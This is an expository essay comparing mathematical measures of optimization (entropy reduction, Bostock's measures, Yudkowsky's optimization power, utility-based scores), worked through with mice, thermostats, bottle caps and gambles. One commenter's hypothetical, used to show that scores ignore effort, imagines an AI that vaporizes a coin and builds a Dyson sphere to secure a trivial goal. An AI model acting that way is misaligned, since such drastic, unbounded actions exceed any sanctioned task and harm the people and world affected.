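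A guessing game shows how much difference it makes. The state is a code of five binary digits. A right guess turns the code into 00000, and a wrong guess replaces it with one of the other 31 codes at random. Suppose two codes are possible, at even odds. A controller that can tell them apart uses 1 bit of information to remove the 1 bit of uncertainty. A blind guess fails half the time and leaves 3.48 bits of uncertainty, so here one bit of information lowers the final entropy by 3.48 bits (own calculation). The theorem still holds because ΔH_blind is zero, the reduction a blind controller achieves when only one code is possible and it guesses that code.

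### Two one-bit worlds

Touchette and Lloyd's running example has a state that is either 0 or 1 and a controller with two actions, "flip" and "leave". If both states start out equally likely, they remain so whether a blind controller flips, leaves or chooses between the two at random. Even with a biased starting state, flipping only swaps the two probabilities, so ΔH_blind is zero. A controller that sees the state can leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, so the outcome is always 0. This removes one bit of entropy and uses one bit of information, since the action reveals the state completely, and one bit is the least the theorem allows for that reduction.

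Suppose there is also a third action, "reset", which turns either state into 0. A blind controller that always resets removes the same bit of entropy without any information about the state. ΔH_blind is now one bit, so the theorem no longer requires a controller to have any information to remove one bit. A sighted controller could still get the same result by flipping every 1 and leaving every 0. Someone who saw only the starting states and the outcomes could not tell the two controllers apart.

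In the world without a reset, suppose the controller's sensor is wrong 20% of the time. If the starting state is a fair coin, the controller has 0.28 bits of information and removes 0.28 bits of entropy, the same figure as for the 80% mouse. But information does not guarantee a reduction in entropy. If the state is already 0 in 90% of runs, the same controller has 0.10 bits of information, yet it raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.72 bits because it flips too many zeros by mistake (own calculation).

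The same thing happens with quantities that vary continuously. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures an error and subtracts the measurement from it. If the error and the sensor's noise follow bell curves of equal width, the sensor supplies half a bit of information. Subtracting the full measurement removes no entropy, because it replaces the error with the sensor's noise. Subtracting half the measurement removes half a bit, which is the most the theorem allows.

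### Whether optimizers need models

The theorem supports a weak version of the common suspicion that anything good at steering the world must contain a model of it. If a controller removes k more bits of entropy than any blind controller could, its actions must carry at least k bits of information about the starting state.

In many cases the difference is zero. A valley gathers balls at the bottom without any controller, so ΔH_blind already includes everything the slope does. The theorem can also greatly underestimate the information a controller uses. Suppose that in the code-guessing game a wrong guess now leaves the code unchanged, all 32 codes are equally likely, and the controller reads the first four digits and always guesses that the fifth is 1. Its actions carry 4 bits of information about the code. The entropy falls from 5 bits to 2.83, a drop of 2.17 bits. A blind controller can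 remove at most 1 bit, which it does when the code is equally likely to be 00000 or the code it guesses. The theorem therefore shows only that the controller uses at least 1.17 bits.

Having information about the state also requires much less than having a model. The controller in the flip-or-leave world needs only to copy one digit and doesn't have to represent what flipping does. The theorem also covers only one action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates it as a bound for a single sighted action and treats repeated actions separately. Touchette and Lloyd extended it to continuous time, but had to condition on the controller's past actions.

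The Good Regulator Theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970, also takes low outcome entropy as the aim. It describes an optimal regulator, while the Touchette–Lloyd bound applies to any controller. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the theorem to regulators with imperfect knowledge of their surroundings.

Stronger conclusions about models seem to require different goals. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* considers agents that maximize a reward over many steps, and calculates how much an observer learns about an environment's laws from knowing its best policy. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Almost every environment has exactly one best policy, and each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning the best policy therefore yields n log₂ m bits, or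 20 bits with 10 states and 4 actions. This is information about how the environment works, which the Touchette–Lloyd theorem doesn't address. But the post acknowledges that it is far from showing that the information inside the agent has the structure of a world model.

### Separating a thermostat from its room

In 2022, J Bostock tried to define optimization without comparing a system to one that does nothing or does not exist, because different versions of "nothing" give different answers. He also wanted the definition to apply to a single action. His first proposal divides the world into two parts, such as a thermostat and a room, and takes the probabilities of their joint states. It then *decorrelates* the parts, so that each keeps its own probabilities but the two are paired at random. Both the real and decorrelated worlds run forward by one step. The score is the entropy of the decorrelated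 world's next state minus the entropy of the real world's next state.

In Bostock's example, the room is hot, warm or cold, and the thermostat is on high, low or off. High warms the room by one level, low keeps it at the same level, and off lets it cool by one level. The current temperature determines the next setting: off if the room is hot, low if it is warm, and high if it is cold. Bostock also describes a better thermostat, which switches to low if the room is cold and the heating is already on high, or if the room is hot and the heating is already off, because in both cases the room is about to be warm. Both thermostats start from three equally likely states: hot and off, warm and low, and cold and high.

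| Start | Next state, first thermostat | Next state, better thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| cold, high | warm, high | warm, low |
| warm, low | warm, low | warm, low |
| hot, off | warm, off | warm, low |

The first thermostat leads to three equally likely next states, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits. Decorrelating the start makes all nine combinations of temperature and setting equally likely, including bad ones such as a hot room with the heating on high. These lead to seven possible next states, with an entropy of 2.7 bits. The first thermostat's score is the difference, 1.1 bits. The better thermostat always reaches the same next state, so the entropy is zero. Decorrelating its start raises the entropy to 2.2 bits, so it scores 2.2 bits.

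The better thermostat scores 2.2 bits in this step and the first scores 1.1 because the better one's own setting is certain, while the first one's remains uncertain. If we count only the temperature, each scores 1.6 bits (own calculation), since both leave the room warm for certain and the room is equally likely to be hot, warm or cold in both decorrelated worlds. Rewarding the difference in settings is still reasonable, because a warm room with the heating left on high will be hot one step later. The first thermostat then cycles through hot and cold indefinitely, while the better one stays at warm and low.

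However, the score is 0 whenever the state of at least one of the two parts is certain. Suppose we know for certain that the room is cold and the heating is on high. Each part then has only one possible state, so pairing them at random changes nothing. The real and decorrelated worlds are identical, and the score is 0 even though the thermostat is warming a cold room. The fixed-cheese mouse scores 0 for the same reason, as it did on I(S; D).

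The score also depends on how correlated the parts are at the start. Bostock tried starting one step earlier, with all nine combinations equally likely and no correlation between room and thermostat, and letting them interact for a step before decorrelating them. The better thermostat then scored 1.1 bits and the first thermostat scored 0. He wanted a measure that would apply to a fully known state, so he also tried nearly certain starting distributions, but an adjusted version of the score shrank toward zero as the starting entropy did. Continuous temperatures were also a problem because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the choice of coordinates.

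### Freezing the system

Bostock's later measure does without entropy. Take one actual history of the world, change something slightly at an early point, and see how much a later quantity changes. Do this twice, once with the system free to respond to the disturbance, and once with the system frozen, meaning that it repeats exactly what it did in the original history. The score is

Op = log ( |effect with the system frozen| / |effect with the system free| )

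where both effects are per unit of disturbance, for a very small disturbance. Suppose a window lets in a little cold air, and the room would be 1 degree colder an hour later if the heater carried on as before. If it is only 0.1 degrees colder with the thermostat free to respond, Op is log 10, or 2.3 with natural logarithms.

If the system compensates perfectly, the disturbance has no effect when the system is free but some effect when it is frozen, so Op is infinite. If the system does not respond to the disturbance, the two effects are equal and Op is zero. If the disturbance has a larger effect when the system is free than when it is frozen, Op is negative. If the disturbance could not have changed the outcome in either case, the ratio of the two effects is 0/0 and Op is undefined.

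The mouse examples have no small disturbances, but we can move the cheese to the other side and apply the same ratio (own calculation). A frozen seeking mouse would miss the cheese, while a free one still gets it, so Op is infinite. Op is undefined for the black-hole mouse. The measure also separates the two versions of the fixed-cheese mouse, because the animal scores infinity and the clockwork toy scores zero. The avoiding mouse also scores infinity, because a frozen one would run into the cheese.

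Freezing a system is still a choice of default, though a more specific one than removing it. Freezing also makes the link with information simple, because a system that does not depend on the disturbed quantity must score zero, as Bostock points out in *Mathematically-Defined Optimization Captures A Lot of Useful Information* (2023).

His first test was a thermostat whose heating or cooling is proportional to the temperature error:

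thermostatₜ = roomₜ₋₁ − d

roomₜ = roomₜ₋₁ − k × thermostatₜ₋₁

Here d is the temperature on the dial and k is the thermostat's strength. A disturbance to the room persists unchanged if the thermostat is frozen, but fades by about a fraction k per step if it is free. With k = 0.01, Op comes to about 10 after 1,000 steps (own calculation). Bostock found that doubling k doubles the score and that adding large swings in the outside temperature leaves it unchanged. But the score keeps growing with time, so a weak thermostat eventually reaches any score a strong one does.

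He then considered a more realistic thermostat with limited power. It heats or cools in proportion to the error near the set point, and runs at full power farther away. Op is zero at full power because a slightly colder room would get the same heating. In a freezing room, Op therefore stays at zero until the heater has brought the temperature close to the set point.

Bostock added up the share of each small disturbance that the thermostat removes, over starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees. With a set point of 25 degrees and a maximum power of 1 degree per unit of time, the total after 10 units was 19.96 degrees. Halving the width of the proportional zone gave 19.61, and halving the power gave 9.98. These totals roughly match the range of starting temperatures that the thermostat can bring to the set point in 10 units of time. At the original power, that range is 20 degrees, 10 on either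 side of the set point.

His other test was the Lorenz system, three equations that serve as a standard example of chaos:

da/dt = 10(b − a)

db/dt = a(ρ − c) − b

dc/dt = ab − (8/3)c

When ρ is 0.8, all three variables settle at zero from any start. Bostock treated *a* as the system, disturbed the starting value of *b*, and found negative scores for the effect on both *b* and *c*, so *a* does not count as optimizing either of them toward zero. Close to zero, a disturbance to *b* fades in proportion to e^(−t) if *a* is frozen. If *a* is free, it picks up the disturbance and feeds it back, which delays the return to equilibrium: the disturbance fades only as e^(−0.18t) in the long run (own calculation). Bostock considers this result important because it means that a future can narrow without any one part of the world narrowing it.

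When he disturbed *c* instead, the free and frozen effects briefly had opposite signs. Their ratio was then negative, so its logarithm would not have been a real number without the absolute values in the formula. With ρ at 28, the system is chaotic, and the scores fluctuated wildly but tended to be negative.

### Certainty of the wrong outcome

None of these measures distinguishes a good outcome from a bad one. In the flip-or-leave world, a controller whose sensor is always wrong leaves every 1 alone and flips every 0. The outcome is always 1, so the controller removes a full bit of entropy, as much as a controller with a perfect sensor does.

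The same applies to Bostock's later measure. In the equations for his proportional thermostat, subtracting the original history from the disturbed one cancels d, so Op is the same whether the thermostat holds the room at 20 degrees or at 45. Bostock suggests that worlds with high Op tend to be good for the optimizing system. That may be true if we infer a system's goal from what it holds steady, in which case the goal of a thermostat that holds the room at 45 degrees is 45 degrees. But someone who wants the room at 20 degrees can't use Op to check whether the thermostat is working toward that.

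A policy that always fails can reduce entropy more than one that almost always succeeds. *Goal-directed optimisation requires information* (2026), a post from a Dovetail research fellowship, gives the example of someone who has to go out on a day with a 50% chance of rain. The person can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home, and succeeds only by going out suitably equipped for the weather. Succeeding 99% of the time removes 0.92 bits of uncertainty about success, but always staying at home removes the full bit, because failure is then certain. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem therefore implies nothing about the successful person's knowledge of the weather, since staying at home, the best blind policy (one that uses no information about the weather), removes more entropy.

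To fix this, the post measures the KL divergence between the outcomes and a goal distribution, which someone has to specify. It proves a bound similar to the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, with an extra correction term, and in the umbrella case this bound does imply that the person must have information about the weather. A goal distribution can also have high entropy. In poker, the best strategy sometimes mixes folding, calling and raising, because a player who always responds to the same hand in the same way is easy to exploit. A measure that rewards low entropy would score a player who always folds higher than one who mixes.

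## Doing better than a default

Entropy reduction gives the avoiding mouse a perfect score because the calculation doesn't rank eating above going hungry. Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, solves this with a preference ordering. We calculate the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system brought about.

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and a system brings about the second best. Two of the eight, the best and the second best, are at least as good, so the share is ¼. Yudkowsky takes the base-2 logarithm and drops the minus sign, which gives 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because all eight outcomes are at least as good. Each extra bit halves the share, so a score of 20 bits means only about one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one achieved.

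Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, so the score depends on how we list them. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list that begins with the laws of physics continuing to hold, followed by a vast number of ways they might break. If a million such entries rank below the first one, doing nothing scores about 20 bits (own calculation). The score also depends on the list's size, even when the extra entries make no practical difference. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that, when looking for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome, it probably doesn't matter whether one searches all programs up to 1 gigabyte or up to 10. But the same answer scores about 72 billion bits more in the larger space, because the added programs are all longer and so rank below it (own calculation).

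The remedy is to weight outcomes by their default probabilities, which Yudkowsky's essay allows for. The score of an outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x, by default)

An outcome scores 2 bits whenever the default chance of doing at least that well is ¼, no matter how many outcomes there are. Keeping the laws of physics intact now scores almost nothing. The formula also works for continuous quantities. In an example from the discussion under *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023), by Alex Altair, the outcome is a number between 0 and 1. Higher numbers rank as better, and the default distribution is uniform. Any exact number has a default probability of zero, but the chance of getting at least 0.9 is one in ten, so 0.9 scores 3.3 bits.

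The score is infinite if the default has zero probability of doing at least this well. This happens if we compare the mice with an absent mouse, which never gets cheese. Even the random mouse then has an infinite average score.

### Scoring the mice

If the default is a mouse that moves by coin flip, eating scores 1 bit and going hungry scores 0. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by averaging over its possible outcomes, and we can score a mouse's general behaviour the same way. The table also gives the scores for the reverse ordering, which ranks going hungry above eating (own calculation, in bits).

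| Case | Score if eating ranks higher | Score if going hungry ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking mouse | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding mouse | 0 | 1 |
| Random mouse | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% mouse | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fixed-cheese mouse | 1 | 0 |
| Black-hole mouse | 0 | 0 |

The ordering separates the seeking mouse from the avoiding mouse, which neither mutual information nor entropy could do. Certainty is also no longer a problem, since the seeking mouse always eats and yet gets the maximum score, because a coin-flipping mouse would often miss the cheese. The black-hole mouse scores 0 under both orderings because the default mouse falls into the black hole too. A system also scores 0 if all the outcomes open to it are equally bad, since the default is then certain to do at least as well. The fixed-cheese mouse gets the maximum score whether it is an animal that smells the cheese or a clockwork toy, because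 the measure depends only on results.

The random mouse behaves exactly like the default, yet it averages half a bit whether the goal is eating or going hungry. Its lucky runs score 1 bit and its unlucky runs score 0, so no negative scores offset the lucky ones. If the default has eight equally likely outcomes, a system that changes nothing averages 1.09 bits. For any continuous default, it averages 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, the highest possible average for such a system under any default (own calculation).

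Making things worse never gives a negative score, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. A modest positive score may therefore come from a system that does harm or from one that helps a little. A system that always produces the fourth best of eight outcomes does slightly better than the typical default result, but it scores 1 bit, less than the 1.09 bits for doing nothing.

Subtracting the default's average from every score would give the seeking mouse 0.5, the 80% mouse 0.3, the random mouse 0 and the avoiding mouse −0.5, and would leave the black-hole mouse at 0 (own calculation). Most people would want this ranking, although the correction fails in a case described below.

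Averages also require knowing how a system behaves in general. On a single run, a random mouse that happens to find the cheese scores as much as the seeking mouse. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrated this with a puzzle with eight positions, of which six are tied for worst, one is better and one is best. A machine that always reaches the best position scores 3 bits. Another machine sometimes reaches only the second best, which scores 2 bits, but nobody knows how often. If it reaches the second best twice and the best once, it averages 2.33 bits, but it may have been unlucky. The commenter proposed calling the score on one occasion "optimization pressure exerted" and reserving "optimization power" for the expected score.

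The distinction matters because bits from independent tasks add up. If the first machine solves two scrambled puzzles, it scores 6 bits in total, although it is no stronger than before. Yudkowsky similarly notes that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue built it once, whereas it had to optimize each game separately.

Adding the scores works only if we score each task separately. Suppose one of two mice eats and the other doesn't. Scored separately, the mice total 1 bit. If we instead rank the results by how many mice eat, three of the four equally likely default results are at least as good as this one, so the pair scores only 0.42 bits (own calculation).

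### Gambles

Averaging causes a more serious problem when an action's results are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and the default gives each a probability of one third. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and another gives the best and worst outcomes a probability of one half each.

| | Expected utility | Average score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 |
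| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Even gamble on best and worst | 2 | 0.79 |

The gamble has the highest score, followed by the default and then the sure thing, which is the reverse of their order by expected utility. Subtracting the default's average doesn't correct this, because the sure thing then gets −0.14 and the gamble 0.07 (own calculation).

This happens because the measure depends only on the order of the outcomes. The best outcome is worth 1.58 bits, the middle one 0.58 and the worst 0, so averaging the bits treats them as utilities. On that scale the best outcome is far better than the middle one, but its actual utility is only slightly higher. Changing the utilities from 0, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 100 would leave every score the same. The measure therefore violates an axiom proposed for measures built on utility functions, which requires that higher expected utility give a higher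 score.

Altair doesn't regard this as a defect. He thinks optimization is only the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and that agents need utilities to choose between gambles but natural selection, for example, does not need them. He has worked entirely with deterministic systems, each of which follows a single path, so there is nothing to average. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the AI Safety Camp research programme, argues that defining optimization by an ordering alone is quite limiting. The three-outcome example supports this claim for any system that acts under uncertainty, which includes most systems people want to measure.

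Yudkowsky had an alternative for such cases. If we know the utility function and the likely consequences of each plan, we can score a plan by how few of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high. A plan with a higher expected utility can never score lower. For the mice, suppose the possible plans are to go toward the cheese, away from it, always left or always right, and that we weight them equally. Only one of the four plans does as well as going toward the cheese, so the seeking mouse scores 2 bits. A mouse that always turns left scores 0.42 bits, and the avoiding mouse scores 0 (own calculation). But this method requires us to decide which plans are possible and how to weight them.

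### Forgetting the optimizer

Even with a suitable ordering, the score can depend entirely on the choice of default. For example, if 99% of patients recover from an illness untreated, a doctor whose patient recovers scores 0.01 bits, even if the patient feels much better than before (own calculation). *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) introduces the term "counterfactual optimization" for systems that move up or down the ordering by default.

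A default can also include the optimizer by mistake. If we score the seeking mouse against its own usual behaviour, it gets 0 bits, because it was always going to eat. Scored the same way, the 80% mouse gets 0.26 bits, so the less reliable mouse scores higher (own calculation).

Abram Demski argues in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that this mistake is hard to rule out in general. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend drives them to the airport. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident that they will reach the airport. To measure how strongly the friend optimizes for getting there, we would compare the friend with someone who turns at random. But we can't get this default from the visitor's actual beliefs. The visitor thinks the car may turn either way at the next junction, and expects it to reach the airport in good time in both cases,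 because the friend knows the way.

The two defaults give very different scores. Suppose the route has ten junctions with two possible turns at each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport. Arriving scores 10 bits against random turns, but 0.03 bits (own calculation) against the visitor's own belief that they have a 98% chance of arriving.

To construct the random driver, the visitor has to forget that the friend is competent while remembering everything else about the car and the city. Demski grants that the way to do this may be clear in many cases, but he suspects that a general procedure would need an "agency detector" to pick out what to forget. If so, we can use the measure to check how well a known agent is doing, but not to find agents.

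A commenter replied that people do this kind of forgetting all the time, with meaningful results, and that sometimes they don't need to. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a natural forest and finds a grid of suburban houses already has a default without an optimizer in it. Someone who admires a friend's competence can imagine what a typical person would have done instead. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version that doesn't rely on an agent detector.

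The commenter also proposed comparing the system's actual path with an average over every path the world could take, which avoids having to identify the agent and remove it. The average includes the optimizer's path, but that path has little effect on it if most of the others don't rise nearly as far up the ordering. However, the average requires a weight for each path, as the commenter acknowledged, so someone still has to choose a default.

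Comparing someone with a typical person also gives a different kind of score from comparing them with chance. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to overlook solutions they find obvious, even ones that a chimpanzee or a snail would find very hard. A solution that any adult would see at once seems probable, so finding it earns little credit. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress. The programs of the time did far better than random noise, but often worse than what people took for granted.

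### Optimization and surprise

Yudkowsky describes the score as how surprised you would be by the outcome if you believed there were no optimizers around. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter objected that this makes optimization depend on ignorance. The more you know about an agent's inner workings, the less its success surprises you. Programmers who know what result their optimization algorithm will reach would have to conclude that it no longer optimizes, and someone who knew everything would have to conclude that nothing is an optimizer.

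Altair replied that the surprise is relative to the assumption that no optimizer is present, whether or not you believe that assumption. Learning how an agent works makes you expect it to succeed, but doesn't make success any more likely in the agent's absence. He added that Yudkowsky's formula measures how much optimization is happening, whereas he defines optimization itself as a system's state moving up an ordering.

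Another reply used the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its builder thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits when it tidies the room. The score doesn't change if the builder studies the robot's design, but it rises if the builder becomes even surer that the room would have stayed untidy. For anyone who distrusts claims about what would have happened, the reply suggests a controlled experiment that sets up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without it, and records what happens each time.

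This answers the objection that more knowledge shrinks every score to zero, but complete knowledge still causes a problem. If the world is deterministic and the experimenter restores the room exactly, then without the robot the room ends up tidy either every time or never. The default chance is then 1 or 0, so the robot's score is zero or infinite (own reasoning). An experimenter who wants a score in between has to vary something, such as the initial mess, and the default depends on how they vary it.

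A commenter on Filan's essay about bottle caps raised a more radical objection, that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand how a system works. The commenter gave the example of bubbles in boiling water, which grow, move toward lower pressure, split and merge, and might seem alive if nobody knew the physics. Filan replied that UCB, a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, still seems to him to be an optimization algorithm, even though he can fully understand and reproduce a program that runs it.

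Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. One commenter compared this to a well-known mistake in reading p-values, which give the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome with a score of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though the default chance of doing so well is only 1 in 1,024. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the actual outcome is with an optimizer compared with how likely it is without one. Making that comparison requires an estimate of how powerful the optimizer would be, in addition to the score.

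### Bottle caps and livers

Filan's objection applies to a family of definitions that he says includes Yudkowsky's. On these definitions, a system optimizes for something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did some other random thing. Suppose an open bottle has a one in four chance of still holding its water after a month, while a capped bottle always does. The cap then scores 2 bits, twice the seeking mouse's score (own calculation). Filan considers this the wrong answer.

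One possible defence, from Yudkowsky's essay, is to call something an optimizer only if no better description makes that label unnecessary. If a coin always comes up heads, we don't need to add that it wants to. A bottle cap is also easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan accepts that this criterion excludes the cap, but he is uncomfortable with it because he thinks some systems should count as optimizers even though they pursue a goal imperfectly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their source code.

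He therefore offers his own liver as a second example, which is less simple to describe. Without it he would die and earn no money, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be if the liver were missing or behaved very differently. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do to make him much richer while the rest of his body works as it does. Yet nobody would say that the liver optimizes his bank balance.

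One commenter replied that both the cap and the liver are products of real optimizers. The removal test would then identify things "downstream" of an optimizer, as a bottle cap is downstream of the people who design it. Filan answered that the test would still fail, because there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the earth's crust, yet the crust is not downstream of anything that optimizes for their number. The commenter then added that the optimizer must have caused the thing in question. This would exclude the crust, but it defines one optimizer in terms of another and leaves open what makes the designer an optimizer.

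Another commenter suggested looking at intermediate steps. The liver affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health, so it would be better to call it a health optimizer. But the liver affects health only through particular chemical reactions, so repeating the argument would eventually make everything a maximizer of its own specific physical effects. The commenter proposed a penalty for complicated goals to prevent this. However, which goals are complicated may depend on who is describing them, since a doctor can state what the liver does to the blood as easily as other people say "health".

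A third suggestion was that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways of acting on it, and connect the two so that its actions tend to advance the goal. This rules out Filan's first example, the cap, because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. It also rules out the second, the liver as an optimizer of the bank account, because the liver senses the blood but not the account. The definition separates the two fixed-cheese mice as well, since the clockwork toy doesn't sense the cheese. But it is hard to decide what counts as an option. The commenter said that a bubble rising through water would be an optimizer if we regard it as having the option of moving some other way, and accepted that vagueness. A thermostat's heater, too, can do only one thing at any given temperature once we know how the wiring works.

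Altair's definition also excludes the cap, because the water in a capped bottle stays where it is, so it doesn't move up any ordering. The 2 bits would then measure how much the cap matters without implying that it optimizes. But a thermostat in a room that is already at 20 degrees doesn't move the room up the ordering either. We could count each small recovery after a draught as a movement, which would include the thermostat but still exclude the cap, since the cap can't return spilled water to the bottle. The definition would then depend on how a system responds to disturbances, as does the researcher Alex Flint's, which requires movement toward a target from many starting points. Dovetail still lists the cap among the difficult cases for a definition of optimization.

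Using removal as the default can also hide a real optimizer. In Filan's example, a Go player has the master Shin Jinseo ready to take over for him. Suppose the player wins 70% of his games and Shin would win 99%. If the default is the game without the player, he scores 0.01 bits on average when winning is ranked above losing, and 2 bits when the ranking is reversed (own calculation). The measure therefore implies that the player is optimizing to lose, which Filan calls clearly wrong. If Shin is absent and the default is random moves that win one game in a thousand, the player averages about 7 bits for the first ranking and almost nothing for the second.

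The commenter who disputed that example added a case in which no choice of removal helps. A woman has lived all her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her overwhelming evidence that the button creates nice paintings, but it destroys them. She likes paintings, so she presses it often. If we use the true probabilities, she scores highly for destroying paintings. Using her beliefs instead gives the right goal, but we then need a way to infer them from her behaviour or her brain.

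### Difficulty and effort

Another objection, from a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is that equally easy actions can get very different scores. Suppose there are two buttons next to each other. One brings about the world that you would rank above all others, and the other gets you a taco. Pressing the first is no harder but scores vastly more bits. The commenter also hesitated to credit enormous optimization power to someone who is maximally happy watching television at home all the time.

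The two buttons' scores differ so much because the default covers all possible worlds, and hardly any of them are as good as the best one. If the default is instead pressing one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. More generally, if the default is a random choice among n equally likely actions, each with a definite result, no action can score more than log₂ n bits (own calculation). This limits how much credit an agent gets for living in a convenient environment. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and a good default would reflect that. This commenter considered finding such a default nearly the whole problem.

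Even with a sensible default, the score doesn't measure how much work a system does. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. The AI might vaporize the coin and then build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a star, to power an endless search for signs that the coin survived. It would still score only about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

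The score also doesn't reflect how hard a solution is to find. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require writing 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two sequences qualify, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a program of a few lines can write it. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Many more sequences qualify, so a solution scores fewer bits, even though the task is harder.

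Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the pattern immediately. Someone who could only try random sequences and learn whether each was right would find the identical digits harder to produce than the music. He concluded that human impressions of difficulty are too complicated to start from, and should instead be built up from optimization power, a simpler notion, and facts about how humans search. That is a fair answer for blind search, but nearly every real optimizer exploits some structure in its problem. Another commenter gave the example of a method that only moves uphill. It will find the top of a single hill but may get stuck on a minor peak in a mountain range. Yet finding the highest point scores the same in both landscapes if they are the same size and each has only one such point.

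Yudkowsky accepted that he was measuring the size of the target and not the shape of the landscape around it. He also distinguished the result from intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimization across many domains. A commenter illustrated the difference with a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then bring about many things that Einstein could not, without being any cleverer than before. Another commenter, returning to the essay years later, distinguished optimization power from effort. We can observe optimization power from a mind's effects, regardless of how it searches, while effort depends on the search method, the number of steps, and the resources each step uses.

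## Measures built on utility functions

Yudkowsky's score depends only on the order of the outcomes, so it can rank a gamble above a sure thing with higher expected utility. It also doesn't reflect how much utility a system missed. Altair, who now defines optimization by an ordering alone, worried about this in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). Suppose two systems achieve outcomes with the same utility, and in both cases the default had a 10% chance of doing at least as well. Both score 3.3 bits. But if the outcomes in that 10% were only slightly better in the first case and vastly better in the second, the second system missed far more. Altair added that the worse outcomes could instead be made far worse in the second case, and then the second system would look more impressive for having avoided them.

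When a measure uses a utility function, its score must also not change with the function's zero or unit. Both are arbitrary, so a score that depends on either one partly measures how somebody wrote the preferences down. In 2023, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a utility-based measure that meets this requirement, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* and its sequel, *Optimisation Measures*. They followed the example of Claude Shannon, who had turned the vague idea of information into a quantity measured in bits.

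### The share of default utility

Yudkowsky's score depends on the share of default *probability* that lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries the share of default *utility* instead. Since utility has no natural zero, the formula measures each outcome from the worst one, w:

OP(x) = −log₂ (A / B)

A = Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(w)], summed over outcomes y at least as good as x

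B = Σ p(y)[u(y) − u(w)], summed over all outcomes

Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change the differences, and a multiplier cancels out, so the score survives rescaling.

The formula was meant to score the second best of three outcomes higher when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst, but it doesn't. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so A equals B for the middle outcome, which scores 0 whatever its utility. The best outcome's score does depend on the utilities, but in a strange way. With default probabilities of one third each, the scores in bits are as follows (own calculation).

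| Utilities | Score of the middle outcome | Score of the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0, 99, 100 | 0 | 0.99 |

Reaching an outcome worth 100 when the alternatives are worth 0 and 1 scores close to 0, because that outcome accounts for nearly all of the default utility. With only two outcomes, both score 0. The seeking, avoiding and random mice therefore get the same score, and the black-hole mouse's score is undefined because the formula becomes 0/0.

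MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the formula for another reason. They wrote that adding a made-up outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility can push the score as low as you like. Nearly all of the default utility would then come from avoiding an outcome that had no chance of happening, so the system would get almost no credit.

Adding an impossible, terrible outcome does change the score, but the score rises rather than falls (own calculation). Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Adding an impossible outcome worth −10 raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.40 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the score approaches 1.58 bits, which is Yudkowsky's score for the best of three equally likely outcomes. Utility is measured from the worst outcome, so a much worse one raises the other three by the same large amount. The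 differences between them then matter less, and each outcome's share of the utility approaches its share of the probability. In general, better outcomes have at least as large a share of the utility as of the probability, so the addition can never lower a score.

The posts' explanation would fit a different formula, the logarithm of (achieved utility − worst utility) / (default utility − worst utility). With this formula, the best outcome scores 0.78 bits, and its score does approach zero as the impossible outcome gets worse (own calculation). Under either formula, an event that cannot happen affects the score, which is reason enough to distrust the measure.

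One commenter proposed measuring utility from the status quo instead of from the worst outcome. The reply was that this leads to division by zero. If the reference point is the default's expected utility, the gains and losses around it cancel, so B is zero.

### Altair's relative rate of change

Altair's 2012 proposal is a score based on how fast expected utility changes while a system acts. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth, because he thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves and so get increasing returns.

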